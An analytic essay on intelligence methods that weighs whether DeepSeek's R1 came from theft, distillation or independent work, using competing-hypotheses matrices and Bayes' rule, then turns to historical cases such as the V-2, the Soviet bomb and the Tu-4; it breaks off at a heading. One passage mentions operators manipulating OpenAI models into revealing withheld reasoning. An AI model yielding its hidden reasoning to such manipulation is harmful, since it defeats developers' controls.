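In step 3 the analyst takes one item of evidence at a time and works across its row. Heuer's basic version uses pluses and minuses, but he suggests it may be useful to put in each cell the probability of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis is true.

To convert the probabilities to ACH scores, this example assigns −2 to any probability of 0.2 or less, −1 to any other probability below 0.5, and 0 to the rest. Positive scores would make no difference, because ACH adds up only the evidence against each hypothesis.

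| Evidence | H1 theft | H2 distillation | H3 own work | H4 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published and replicated method | 0.2 (−2) | 0.4 (−1) | 0.8 (0) | 0.6 (0) |
| Reported extraction of American models' answers | 0.5 (0) | 0.8 (0) | 0.4 (−1) | 0.5 (0) |
| No known theft of weights | 0.6 (0) | 0.95 (0) | 0.95 (0) | 0.95 (0) |
| ACH total | −2 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The first figure in the first row is low because a developer that publishes stolen methods risks the victim recognising its own work. A distiller could publish a real method and leave out the teacher model, but outsiders who followed the paper would be more likely to fall short of its results. H4 gets a slightly lower figure than H3 because experienced engineers may rely on tricks that never appear in a paper.

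In the second row, own work gets 0.4 because many developers collect other models' answers whether or not they need them. In the third row, theft gets 0.6 because a victim might not notice it or might keep quiet. The other three get 0.95 instead of 1 because someone might report a theft that never happened or that had nothing to do with R1.

In step 4, the analyst can remove evidence that doesn't help distinguish between the hypotheses. The closeness of R1's scores to o1's is the obvious candidate, since all four hypotheses are meant to explain it. DeepSeek's denial can go too, though it is perhaps worth slightly more than most denials, because its researchers could lose their reputations by lying to a journal's referees. Heuer advises keeping a separate list of the removed evidence so that others can see it.

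The example leaves out two pieces of evidence that do have some value. The first is the low claimed cost. According to the supplement, turning the base model into R1 cost $294,000, on top of the roughly $6 million that DeepSeek spent on the base model. In the earlier table of indicators, a very low claimed cost was 1.5 times as likely after distillation as after independent development. The second is DeepSeek's earlier papers, which favor independent development by a factor of about 1.7. Leaving out only one of these would bias the result, but they nearly cancel out, so leaving out both changes it little.

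### Why the matrix favours the wrong hypothesis

Step 5 is to work down the columns and find the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. Here that is knowledge carried by people, with a score of 0. Distillation and own work tie at −1, and theft comes last at −2.

The example doesn't show that DeepSeek owed R1 to staff from leading laboratories, because none of the three items concerns whom DeepSeek hired. H4 ranks first only because the example contains no evidence that could contradict it. An analyst could look for such evidence fairly easily, since the supplement lists R1's authors by name and she could find out where each of them had worked before. If hardly any had worked at a leading laboratory, H4 would become much less likely.

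The scoring also loses information. The published and replicated method is quite likely under own work (0.8) and less likely under H4 (0.6), but both hypotheses get a 0. A difference of 0.01, which is finer than any analyst can judge, can also change a score if it crosses a threshold. If the analyst lowered H4's figure for reported extraction from 0.5 to 0.49, H4 would score −1 and tie with distillation and own work. If she raised theft's figure for the published method from 0.2 to 0.21, theft would also score −1, although it would still explain the evidence far worse than the other three.

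Heuer would not have accepted the result either. He calls the count of minuses a rough ranking, because some evidence matters more than the rest, and he insists that the analyst, not the matrix, must make the decision. If the analyst disagrees with the matrix, he tells her to look for the factor she left out and add it. Here she left out both how strongly each item supports a hypothesis and how plausible each hypothesis was to begin with.

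### The same evidence with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule takes account of both, using the same multiplying and rescaling as in the earlier example of the odd phrases, but with three items of evidence instead of one. Multiplying them together assumes that the items are independent once one knows which hypothesis is true, which seems close enough to right here.

The example uses priors of 5% for theft, 30% for distillation, 55% for independent development and 10% for knowledge carried by people. The 5% is the working figure from the section on starting odds. The split among the other three is a fairly uncertain judgment.

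| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of all three items | Prior × evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 theft | 0.05 | 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.060 | 0.0030 | 1% |
| H2 distillation | 0.30 | 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.304 | 0.0912 | 31% |
| H3 own work | 0.55 | 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.304 | 0.1672 | 58% |
| H4 people | 0.10 | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.285 | 0.0285 | 10% |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.2899 | 100% |

Each result is the figure in the fourth column divided by 0.2899. For own work, for instance, 0.1672 ÷ 0.2899 is about 58%.

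Own work now ranks first and H4 third, which is more sensible than the ACH ranking. But the evidence barely changed the probabilities of distillation, own work and H4 from their priors. Its main effect was to lower the probability of theft from 5% to 1%.

Own work leads only because it started with a higher probability. As the third column shows, the three items together have the same probability, 0.304, under distillation and own work. The published method is twice as likely if DeepSeek did its own work (0.8 versus 0.4), but the reported extraction is twice as likely if DeepSeek depended on distillation (0.8 versus 0.4), so the two cancel out. An analyst who started with 55% for distillation and 30% for own work would finish with 58% and 31% from the same evidence.

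To settle the disagreement, the two analysts would have to argue about how often Chinese developers that catch up this quickly have depended on distillation, or look for new evidence.

### Changing the assumptions

Step 6 is a sensitivity analysis, which means changing one assumption at a time to see whether the conclusion still holds. The simplest way is to remove each item of evidence in turn. The table also includes two changes to the priors and one to a disputed figure in the matrix. Some rows add up to 101% because of rounding.

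| Version | H1 theft | H2 distillation | H3 own work | H4 people | ACH favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1% | 31% | 58% | 10% | H4 |
| Without the published and replicated method | 3% | 46% | 42% | 10% | H1, H2 and H4 tie |
| Without the reported extraction | 1% | 19% | 70% | 10% | H3 and H4 tie |
| Without "no known theft" | 2% | 31% | 57% | 10% | H4 |
| Priors of H2 and H3 swapped | 1% | 58% | 31% | 10% | H4 |
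| All four priors at 25% | 6% | 32% | 32% | 30% | H4 |
| Published method 0.7 under distillation, not 0.4 | 1% | 45% | 47% | 8% | H2 and H4 tie |

Theft stays unlikely in every version. Even if its prior were 15%, the top of the range in the section on starting odds, its final probability would be only about 3%. Treating H1 as mostly stolen methods also changes little. Theft of methods is harder to notice, so the figure for "no known theft" might be 0.8 instead of 0.6, but that raises the result only from 1.0% to 1.4%. Given these figures, an analyst can be fairly confident that theft was not the main explanation.

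The ranking of independent work above distillation is much less stable. It reverses if we give the published method no weight as evidence, and independent work's lead nearly disappears if we assume that a distiller would probably have published a method others could replicate. That assumption is quite reasonable, because DeepSeek could have developed its reinforcement learning honestly and still used an American model's answers to give R1 a better start. The published method would then have worked well for others too.

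Heuer recommends going back to the original sources for the most important items and asking whether anyone could have manipulated them. DeepSeek wrote the account of its own method and would gain from not mentioning a teacher model. Outsiders can download R1-Zero and measure its scores, but they can't tell from the model alone what DeepSeek trained it on. OpenAI would gain from a broad accusation, and the most detailed public version of it is mostly about later models. An analyst who decided that the accusation is not evidence about R1 would use the row without the reported extraction and put the probability that R1 was DeepSeek's own work at 70%.

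The three items are coarse and probably give too little weight to the details of R1's training. R1-Zero reached 77.9% on the AIME without training on worked examples, and its base model's training data ended before o1-preview came out. If both statements are true, the probability that R1's mathematics is DeepSeek's own work is considerably higher than 58%. But DeepSeek is the only source for both, so counting them in full would mean assuming most of the answer. It would also help to split the question, as the section on hypotheses recommends, because the case for own work is stronger for mathematics than for programming.

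### Reporting the result and finding better evidence

In step 7 the analyst reports all four results and explains what they depend on. A one-word verdict of "independent" would hide a 31% chance of distillation. Even "probably independent" could mislead, because Heuer points out that "probably" could mean anything from 55% to 85%, and the estimate for independent development is only 58%. The reader also needs to know that independent development ranks first because of the starting odds, while the low figure for theft comes partly from the evidence.

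Step 8 is to identify what would change the conclusion. The probabilities of distillation and own work differ by less than a factor of two, so one good piece of evidence could reverse their order. Raising distillation from 31% to 90% would take evidence about 20 times as likely under distillation as under the other hypotheses. For own work, a factor of about 7 would be enough to reach 90%.

More accusations and denials won't achieve this. These four kinds of evidence might:

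| Evidence | If R1 depended on distillation | If R1 was DeepSeek's own work | Who could provide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worked examples used to train R1, with the origin of each | Many come from an American model | Nearly all come from R1-Zero and other DeepSeek models | DeepSeek |
| American companies' logs from autumn 2024 | Bulk requests for worked solutions, shortly before R1's training | Few such requests, or requests unrelated to reasoning | OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic |
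| Dated records of R1-Zero's training | Large gains begin only after DeepSeek starts collecting answers | Large gains come before any collection | DeepSeek |
| A full-scale repeat of the method on a base model with no AI-written text in its training data | The result falls well short of R1 | The result comes close to R1 | Any laboratory with enough chips |

The worked examples would probably be the best evidence, if an independent examiner could check that the set was complete. Even if DeepSeek disclosed them honestly, it might not know where all of them came from. DeepSeek states in a policy document quoted in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* that it gets proprietary datasets from outside suppliers under signed agreements. A supplier could have used an American model to write the answers without telling DeepSeek. R1 might then have depended on distillation even though DeepSeek's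 researchers sincerely denied it.

The American companies could release their logs without DeepSeek's cooperation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September 2026, describes an attempt to extract the reasoning that OpenAI withholds from its models' users. It dates the earliest activity to the first week of July and explains that the operators manipulated the models into reproducing this reasoning. That campaign came too late to affect R1, but an equally specific account of autumn 2024 would be valuable, because a developer trying to build a model like R1 would have wanted o1's hidden reasoning.

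Suppose OpenAI let an independent examiner confirm that accounts linked to DeepSeek had collected worked solutions to mathematics problems in bulk before R1's training. The analyst might put the probability of such a finding at 0.6 under distillation, 0.1 under own work, 0.15 under H4 and 0.2 under theft. She should replace the row for reported extraction with these figures, because the finding and the accusation are the same evidence at different levels of detail. Distillation would then rise to 57% and own work fall to 35%. If she added the figures as a fourth row instead, she would count the same evidence twice and get 72% for distillation.

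The full-scale repeat would be the hardest to arrange and perhaps to interpret. To be sure it excluded AI-written text, a laboratory would have to train its base model mainly on material from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. That model would also miss two years of ordinary mathematics and code, so if it fell short of R1, the laboratory couldn't be certain why. Success would be much easier to interpret, because it would show that a laboratory could get from a base model to R1 without another model's answers, even ones included by accident.

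## Mirror-imaging and other assumptions about the rival

Most of the figures in the R1 matrix depend on a guess about how DeepSeek would behave. For example, the analyst put the chance that a thief would publish its method at 0.2, because the victim might recognise its own work. That would worry an American company, which the victim could sue, but a company in Hangzhou might not care. Raising the figure to 0.6 would increase the final probability of theft from 1% to 3%. That is a small change, but assuming that a rival would act as one would oneself can cause much larger errors.

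### How mirror-imaging causes opposite errors

Analysts often resort to mirror-imaging when they know too little about the other side, as Richards Heuer explains in his chapter *Keeping an Open Mind*. In 1977, for example, American agencies had evidence of what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa. Many analysts, especially those who knew least about the country, dismissed the evidence because they saw no enemy on which South Africa could usefully drop a bomb, but it went on to build six.

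An analyst can miss theft in the same way. Suppose she works in a country whose laboratories lead the field and have little to gain from stealing. She assumes that a rival with good engineers wouldn't bother to steal either, and sets her prior for theft at 0.5% instead of 5%. Investigators then catch an insider with copied files and a link to the developer, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 15 in the earlier table of indicators. Her estimate rises only to 7%, while a colleague who started at 5% would reach 44%.

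She will make the opposite error if she assumes that a rival must follow her own side's route. In the table, the chance of catching up within six months was 80% after theft and 60% after independent work. If she thinks nobody can build a leading model without an American company's budget, she might lower the second figure to 5%. With a prior of 5% for theft, the rival's speed would then raise her probability of theft to 46% instead of 7%, and the difference would come entirely from her assumption about budgets.

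### The rocket that British experts thought was too heavy

In late 1942 an agent told London that Germany was testing a long-range rocket near the Baltic coast. This was the V-2, which first hit London in September 1944. *The Threat From Long-Range Weapons*, a chapter of the British official history, describes how the government's experts tried to work out what it was like. A paper of April 1943 suggested a rocket 95 feet long, fired from a launcher about 100 yards long. These figures seem to have been based on an unstated assumption that the rocket used solid fuel. The V-2 used alcohol and liquid oxygen, but British rocket engineers were used to cordite, a solid propellant, and had paid little attention to liquid fuels.

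In June, photographs of the German research station at Peenemünde showed rockets that seemed to be about 38 feet long. The British didn't know what fuel they used and estimated their weight at 60 to 100 tons, when the V-2 actually weighed nearly 13. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, found it hard to believe that the Germans would build anything so unwieldy, and suspected a hoax to hide another weapon, possibly a flying bomb. According to Hunt's *Lost In Space*, he also doubted that Germany would invest so heavily in such an inefficient weapon. The V-2 was inefficient, but Hitler badly wanted an answer to the Allied bombing of Germany, and Britain had no defence against a rocket.

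R. V. Jones, who ran scientific intelligence at the Air Ministry, tested the hoax theory by checking whether Peenemünde was important. A successful hoax would probably lead the British to bomb the station, so a hoax made sense only if the station was unimportant. In his lecture *Scientific Intelligence* (1947), Jones recalled obtaining a German clerk's circular about petrol coupons. It listed experimental stations, apparently in order of importance, and put Peenemünde above some that the British knew to be important. The clerk had no reason to deceive anyone, since he could hardly have expected the British to read it.

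The experts changed their minds about feasibility after Isaac Lubbock, a fuel specialist at an oil company, visited the United States that summer. Engineers there showed him a liquid rocket fuel and a pump that could replace the heavy bottles of compressed air that the British had thought necessary. Within days of his return, he sketched a liquid-fuel rocket about the size of those in the photographs. Ten of the eleven members of an expert committee then agreed that such a rocket could carry a warhead of one to five tons for 200 miles. The government already had some of this expertise at home. An obituary of the engineer Geoffrey Gollin in The Independent describes wartime work on a British liquid-fuel rocket by a Shell team that Lubbock led.

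Even then, the experts kept many of their old assumptions. In November they still thought a rocket of 60 to 70 tons was possible, and they insisted it would need a mortar or a separate first stage to launch. Intelligence staff wasted months looking for the mortars, though the Germans could launch the V-2 from a simple platform. The same mistake led those who believed in the rocket to overestimate the danger. They expected a ten-ton warhead, but the real one weighed just under a ton. Officials calculated that one rocket an hour for a month could in theory kill 108,000 people in London.

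Jones contrasted the experts' estimate of 80 tons with his own correct prediction of 12 tons and a one-ton warhead. But according to Hunt, Jones had also once thought the warhead could weigh up to ten tons, and revised his estimate in 1944.

Experts who are sure that a rival couldn't have built something need another explanation for the evidence. Cherwell's explanation was a hoax, and nobody in this dispute suspected theft. An AI analyst in his position would have a working model in front of her, so she would be more likely to suspect theft.

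American experts made a similar mistake about the Soviet Alfa submarine in the 1970s. Thamm (2007), in *Unravelling a Cold War Mystery*, recalls that analysts thought Soviet designers only improved proven technology. At two meetings the CIA convened, most outside specialists doubted that a shipyard could weld thick titanium plates into a hull. Soviet shipyards were already doing it, though with great difficulty. Thamm was the naval analyst who argued that they could, so he is describing a dispute he won, but the submarines' later performance supports him.

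### The belief that Chinese laboratories can only follow

This belief has some basis, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, partly shared it. Mok's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, published at Stanford soon after R1's release, reports that Liang thought most Chinese companies were used to following, and that they had enough money but lacked confidence and the ability to organise talented people. Most of DeepSeek's Chinese competitors were content to build applications on open models such as Meta's Llama, but Liang wanted to build artificial general intelligence, a machine that could understand or learn tasks as a person can. Because DeepSeek had limited access to advanced chips, he concentrated on new model designs. He hired recent graduates and doctoral students from leading Chinese universities and let them largely choose their own work.

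Much of this account relies on an interview Liang gave in July 2024, and founders tend to describe their companies as exceptions. DeepSeek may also have had more chips than people assumed. According to Mok, it had bought 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips and had another 50,000 H800s, about 24 times the 2,048 it reported using to train V3. His figures need checking, because he prices the H800s at $50 million, or $1,000 each, which is far too low. DeepSeek acknowledged having about a quarter of the computing power of its American competitors. An analyst should check how much computing power a rival had before treating its success as surprising.

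Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, studied where the company's researchers had trained. They took the 223 people credited on five DeepSeek papers, including the one on R1, and looked them up in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research. From the catalogue they traced the universities and employers of 201 of them:

| Affiliations over the researcher's career | Researchers | Share of the 201 |
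|---|---|---|
| At least one in China | 197 | 98% |
| Only in China | 111 | 55% |
| At least one in the United States | 49 | 24% |
| In the United States for just one year | 31 | 15% |
| In the United States for five years or more | 9 | 4% |

Thirty-one people worked on all five papers. OpenAlex had affiliations for 28 of them, of whom 14 had spent time outside China and eight had American ties. Evidently, DeepSeek didn't need a staff trained mainly in America.

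Some of the records probably belong to other people with the same names. The list of American institutions includes a children's hospital, a cancer centre and two large drug companies. Zegart and Johnston also count Liang among the researchers who moved back and forth between China and the United States, although he studied in Hangzhou and then ran a hedge fund there. A stranger's record usually adds foreign ties, so the share of researchers who never left China is probably higher than 55%. It also adds publications, which weakens Zegart and Johnston's conclusion that the researchers were more experienced than people thought.

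These figures help test the hypothesis that R1 depended on knowledge people brought from leading laboratories, which the worked example left at 10% for lack of evidence. The study's list of American institutions includes Google once, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. OpenAlex relies on publications, though, so it would miss an engineer who had worked at OpenAI without publishing. If the analyst thinks such a list would occur 40% of the time if the hypothesis were true and 90% of the time if it were false, the probability of the hypothesis falls from 10% to about 5%.

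DeepSeek's earlier published work is the best evidence against the "only follow" view. Its V2 model, released in May 2024, used a new design for the part that keeps track of earlier text. By the company's own figures, V2 needed 93% less memory for this than its previous large model. DeepSeek could therefore do original work, though we can't infer from this how it taught R1 to reason.

### The belief that talent and open papers rule out copying

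Zegart and Johnston did not examine whether DeepSeek copied anything. People who cite its homegrown staff as proof that it copied nothing are confusing what DeepSeek could do with what it did. Successful thieves often have skilled staff too, because using stolen methods takes skill. If 90% of successful independent developers and 80% of successful thieves have strong staff, the likelihood ratio for theft is about 0.9, which lowers a 5% probability of theft only to about 4.5%.

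The Alfa submarine combined original work and copying. Soviet engineers had built a titanium hull that American experts thought was beyond them, but Thamm concluded that they had copied the submarine's escape sphere, a chamber that could carry the crew to the surface, from a West German design. An analyst who knew about only one of these parts might have decided that the engineers didn't need to copy, or that they could only copy.

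Open papers show that a rival could have developed its AI lawfully, but not that it did. They also often leave out what a developer who had read them would most want to steal, such as the details of the training data. Liang's wish to stop following others was about model designs. His engineers could have been proud of their own design and still seen nothing wrong with training it on answers from another company's model, especially when American developers do the same.

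### Writing the assumptions down

A key assumptions check is the simplest remedy. *Key Assumptions Check*, a short guide to the technique, recommends doing one at the start of a project and again before finalising a judgment. The analyst writes down her current conclusion where everyone can see it, lists every premise it depends on, including unstated ones, and challenges each. Heuer suggests concentrating on the assumptions that would change the conclusion if wrong, and asking how one would know if they were already out of date.

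For DeepSeek, the list might include these:

| Assumption | Error it encourages | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| It had too few chips for much experimenting | Seeing copying that didn't happen | Purchase or electricity records that point to a larger stock |
| OpenAI's route to a reasoning model was the only one | Seeing copying that didn't happen | Another laboratory gets there by a cheaper public method |
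| Its engineers were too good to need help | Missing copying | Training records with large gains soon after it collected another model's answers |
| It would have been afraid of getting caught | Missing copying | Similar companies that used stolen files and suffered little for it |

The check fails when everyone taking part shares the same assumption. A group of cordite experts might never have listed "the rocket burns solid fuel" as an assumption. Heuer describes a CIA office that had three analysts from other branches review each report. None of them specialised in the subject, which made it easier to spot hidden assumptions. But a generalist might have asked about the fuel without knowing that a pump could make liquid fuel practical, so it helps to include someone from a neighbouring technical field, like Lubbock.

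### Playing the rival

Heuer recommends role-play, by which he means several people taking different parts and acting them out. Most analysts only try to imagine what a rival is thinking, and he argues that acting out a role breaks habits of thought that imagining it does not. He found that a group could run a useful game in a day, starting from the real situation and one invented intelligence report.

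A game about R1 could start in September 2024 with the news that OpenAI has released o1-preview. Players would take the roles of DeepSeek's founder, its head of research, the engineer who allocates its chips and a local official, and decide what to do next. They should include people who have worked in Chinese technology companies, because a group of Washington analysts would probably act out its own assumptions. In the V-2 dispute, someone who knew the German army could have explained that its artillery officers wanted a long-range rocket because the Treaty of Versailles had left them short of guns.

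Players who know the rival may have left its country years ago, or may have a grudge against it. Everyone also knows how the real story turned out, and may steer the game towards it. Heuer himself says that gaming gives no right answer. If the players choose to distil OpenAI's model, the analyst learns that the choice is plausible, but not how likely it was, so she shouldn't enter the result in the matrix as evidence.

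### Asking engineers to reproduce the result

Lubbock's sketch did more to change minds than months of argument about whether a rocket was possible. An analyst can run a similar test for an AI model by giving capable engineers the same chips, budget and time the rival had, along with the papers and open models available then, and seeing how close they get. If they succeed, she should raise her estimate of how often honest work could produce the result.

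But success shows only that the route was possible, and failure may mean only that the engineers overlooked a technique. The test also gets harder to run fairly over time, because engineers who try to reproduce R1 today have read DeepSeek's paper, and the AI model that helps them write code was probably trained on it too. Even a good test can leave a wrong starting assumption uncorrected. After Lubbock's design, the British had the right kind of fuel but still expected a rocket about five times too heavy.

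Jones argued that a technical expert should be one of the analyst's sources but should not have the final word. In 1940 an authority on radio waves told the British government that German bombers couldn't be using a radio beam over England, because the beam wouldn't bend far enough around the earth. His opinion nearly led officials to cancel the flight that found the beam. Jones thought that if an expert's opinion conflicted with the other evidence, that was a good reason to recheck both.

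### The allied-country test

The last remedy is to ask whether analysts would call the same evidence theft if the company were in France or Japan. The analyst rewrites the evidence without the company's name or country and gives it to colleagues who haven't worked on the case. She tells half of them that the company is French and half that it is Chinese. She then asks how likely each piece of evidence would be if the company had stolen the AI, and how likely if it had developed the AI independently. If the ratio between those two likelihoods differs between the groups, and no one can name a fact that explains the difference, she should use the same ratio for both countries.

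The US Navy's assumption about the Alfa submarine would have failed this test. Its nuclear specialists thought it impossible to run a nuclear submarine with a very small crew, so analysts shelved reports that the Soviets were doing it. But Thamm notes that some Western navies had already automated their submarines with considerable success.

A developer's nationality can still be relevant. An analyst may reasonably set a higher prior for theft if the country's spies often steal technology for its companies, as long as she doesn't count nationality again as evidence. Nationality can also change what a fact means. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so a Chinese developer that wants even a few of Claude's answers has to get them indirectly. A French developer could open an account, so its use of thousands of false ones would be stronger evidence that it was hiding something.

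The test is also hard to run on a famous case such as DeepSeek, because most colleagues would recognise it from the evidence alone. If both groups dismiss the evidence, they may both be wrong, because analysts can trust an ally too much.

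## Past cases where copying was missed

A rival needs good engineers and factories to use what it copies, so analysts who underestimate a rival can miss its copying as easily as its independent development. American intelligence made this mistake about the Soviet atomic bomb, and Western observers were slow to believe that the Soviets could copy an American bomber.

### The Soviet atomic bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Five days earlier, the CIA had circulated a report giving mid-1953 as the most probable date. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, traces how the estimate developed:

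| Date of estimate | Earliest date for a bomb | Most probable date |
|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | 1950 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| June 1947 | January 1950 | None given |
| December 1947 | 1951 | None given, but doubtful before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| August 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

An estimate by several agencies in July 1949 gave the same dates as the last two rows. According to Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified documents on the episode, another CIA paper repeated the mid-1953 date on 20 September, after an American aircraft had collected radioactive debris from the Soviet test. President Truman announced the test on 23 September.

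The analysts could learn very little about Soviet laboratories, so they relied on the supply of uranium, which they thought they could measure. Prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had little good ore, and the United States and Britain had bought up nearly everything else. Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* puts their share of the world's known uranium at 97%. But hardly anyone had looked for uranium before the war, because it had few uses, so there could be much more than the known deposits.

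Evidence soon arrived from Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, that the Soviets had more. In December 1946 a chemical engineer there reported that his plant was making very pure calcium for the Soviet Union. By January it was shipping 30 tons a month, when the United States made three to five tons a year. The only plausible use for that much calcium of that purity was to separate uranium metal from its ore. Shipping papers later showed three rail cars of it leaving for a Soviet uranium plant, and wartime aerial photographs supported the engineer's production figures.

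This was enough calcium to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts estimated that the Soviets had about 2,700 tons of uranium in stocks and reserves, which would have run out in under four years at that rate. They trusted their figure for the reserves and decided that the Soviet programme was going badly, when they could have concluded that the figure was too low.

The calcium order should have made even an analyst who strongly believed in the uranium shortage doubt it. Suppose she was 95% sure that the Soviets were short. She might think they would order this much calcium 60% of the time if they had plenty of uranium and 2% of the time if they didn't. That likelihood ratio of 30 would raise the probability that they had plenty from 5% to 61%.

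In July 1948 the CIA told Truman that it had underestimated Soviet reserves. But in its *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, the correction only increased the number of bombs the Soviets might have by 1955. The most probable date for the first bomb stayed at mid-1953.

By the following July the analysts knew much more. A State Department note on that month's estimate put Soviet uranium production at 570 to 850 tons a year, most of it from Saxony and Czechoslovakia. It reported signs that the Soviets had finished a plant for extracting plutonium, and definite proof of a large programme to make heavy water. A reactor needs a material to slow neutrons down, and either heavy water or graphite works. If the Soviets used only heavy water, they couldn't make enough plutonium for a bomb before mid-1951. In fact Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, had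 told Stalin in 1946 that he had chosen graphite because it was quicker, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*. The note allowed for a graphite reactor, but the analysts had heard no rumours of suitable graphite, and they didn't change the most probable date.

### What the spies contributed

None of the estimates allowed for espionage, although the Soviets had been getting secret material on the bomb since 1941. According to the historian David Holloway, in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), a British official named John Cairncross gave them a secret report in October 1941 concluding that a bomb was feasible. Moscow did nothing with it for about a year, partly because the German army was approaching and partly because the head of the secret police suspected a trap. When Kurchatov finally read it, he concluded that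 a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet scientists had thought.

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, contributed more. He warned the Soviets that some plutonium atoms split spontaneously, which is a serious problem for a bomb designer. They couldn't have discovered this themselves because they had no plutonium to test. He also gave them a detailed description of the plutonium bomb the Americans used on Nagasaki, and the first Soviet bomb was a copy of it. Yulii Khariton, the chief designer of the Soviet bomb, told Holloway that he and Kurchatov had chosen the American design because they were under pressure to be quick.

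Most of the Soviet scientists didn't know about the stolen papers. Kurchatov shared them with only a few others, so his colleagues credited him with remarkable intuition or assumed that another Soviet group had worked on the same problem. They still had to do their own calculations and experiments. They could therefore have sincerely denied copying and supported the denial with years of genuine dated records, which makes both the denials and the records weaker evidence of independent development.

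Most estimates of the time the spies saved are between one and two years. Burr, citing Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb*, gives "a year or two". A 1995 profile of the book by the Carnegie Corporation of New York gives a vaguer "months or even years". History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a recent estimate of six months to two years for Fuchs alone.

People on both sides of the Cold War gave similar estimates of how much time spying saved the Soviet bomb project. Georgy Flerov, a physicist on the project, thought the spies had saved one or two years at most, according to Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017). Gordon Dean, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, said in November 1950 that Fuchs had saved the Soviets between one and two years (*Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*). Flerov had reason to play down the spies' contribution and Dean had reason to exaggerate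 it, so their agreement is stronger evidence than either estimate alone. A biography of another spy, Melita Norwood, credits her with speeding up the Soviet bomb by five years, but History News Network's *British spy Melita Norwood helped speed up USSR's atomic bomb programme* calls the book controversial and notes that its author was a friend of hers.

### Whether the spies explain the wrong date

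If espionage saved the Soviets one to two years, they would have tested a bomb between August 1950 and August 1951 without it. The CIA's most probable date was about two to three years later than that. The total error was nearly four years, so missing the spies accounts for a quarter to a half of it. Most of the rest came from misjudging Soviet uranium and industry.

Some American physicists did better without allowing for spies either. Leo Szilard told Congress in October 1945 that the Soviets might need six years, and Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz estimated five years in 1946, which put all three estimates at about 1951. Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project and knew more of its secrets than anyone, gave estimates of up to 20 years. Gordin points out that Groves was right about the obstacles, since uranium and industry did slow the Soviets down more than physics did. But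 Groves didn't anticipate how much Stalin would sacrifice to overcome them. By 1951 the Soviet project employed more than 600,000 people, about half of whom were mining uranium or looking for it.

American experience was quite an accurate timetable for the Soviet bomb, although Steury blames part of the error on the analysts' use of it, which sounds like mirror-imaging. The Americans started their first reactor in December 1942 and tested a bomb 31 months later. The Soviets started theirs in December 1946, and adding 31 months gives July 1949, only a few weeks before the Soviet test. The close match was partly luck, because the Soviets gained time from the stolen design but lost about a year to reactor trouble. Still, the analysts would have come close if they had used the American pace as their best guess. In June 1947 they used it as the worst case, which gave January 1950. The later estimate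 of mid-1953 added another three and a half years, probably because they thought the lack of uranium and imported equipment would hold the Soviets back.

The analysts believed the Soviets were short of uranium and, according to Steury, judged that this cancelled out any advantage the Soviets might have gained from espionage. That reasoning is sound if the shortage is real, just as stolen software saves a company no time if it's still waiting for chips. Until at least July 1950, six months after Fuchs had confessed, the analysts believed that the Soviets had gained nothing from spying on the American project.

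A key assumptions check would have been the best remedy. Analysts would have doubted that the Soviets had only the known reserves if they had written that assumption down next to the calcium figures. They also needed to ask separately what the Soviets might have stolen. At a hearing in October 1949, Senator Edwin Johnson asked why the Soviets would have hit on the best method "without a little assistance". The CIA's director replied that Soviet scientists were very good, which was true but didn't answer the question.

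### The Tu-4 bomber

The United States knew that the Soviets had four of its B-29 bombers. Three had made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East in 1944, and a fourth had crashed there. The Soviets secretly let the crews go home through Iran but kept the aircraft. They had also asked the United States for 120 B-29s and received none, so they clearly wanted the bomber, and the only real uncertainty was whether they could copy it.

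The B-29 was probably the most complicated aircraft in the world at the time, and it had cost more to develop than the atomic bomb. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009) describes how the designer Andrei Tupolev copied it on Stalin's orders, given in June 1945 with a two-year deadline. His engineers took one aircraft apart, kept a second for reference and flew the third. They measured, weighed and photographed every piece and identified its material. According to Warfare History Network, the work involved 900 research institutes and factories and 105,000 drawings.

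Even the aluminium sheet was a problem, because Soviet mills worked in metric sizes and couldn't match the American thicknesses. Engineers had to choose for each part between a slightly thicker, heavier sheet and a thinner, weaker one, but they still kept the finished aircraft within 1% of its planned weight. The computers that aimed the guns remotely needed parts that Soviet industry had never made. The engine was easier, because Soviet factories had built American Wright engines under licence for years and already had a suitable one of their own.

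On 3 August 1947, three new Tu-4 bombers flew over an air show in Moscow. Western observers first assumed they were the missing B-29s. Then a fourth aircraft appeared, a passenger version called the Tu-70. The Soviets had only three B-29s that could fly, and none was an airliner, so the observers realized that Soviet factories could build the design. CBS News reports that American intelligence officials suspected a copy soon after the show.

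By then the copying had been going on for two years. An analyst in 1945 could have written "they will copy the B-29" on her list and asked what signs the work would leave, such as orders for unfamiliar parts at hundreds of factories. The Soviet Union was so closed that she might not have seen many of these signs, but she would have been less likely to explain away the first three bombers. Asking American engineers whether the Soviets could copy the plane might have made things worse, since the engineers knew how hard the B-29 had been to build.

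In an AI case, doubts about a rival's industry are a reason to expect a similar delay if the rival copies a chip design, but not if it runs a stolen model on chips it already has.

### The Farewell dossier

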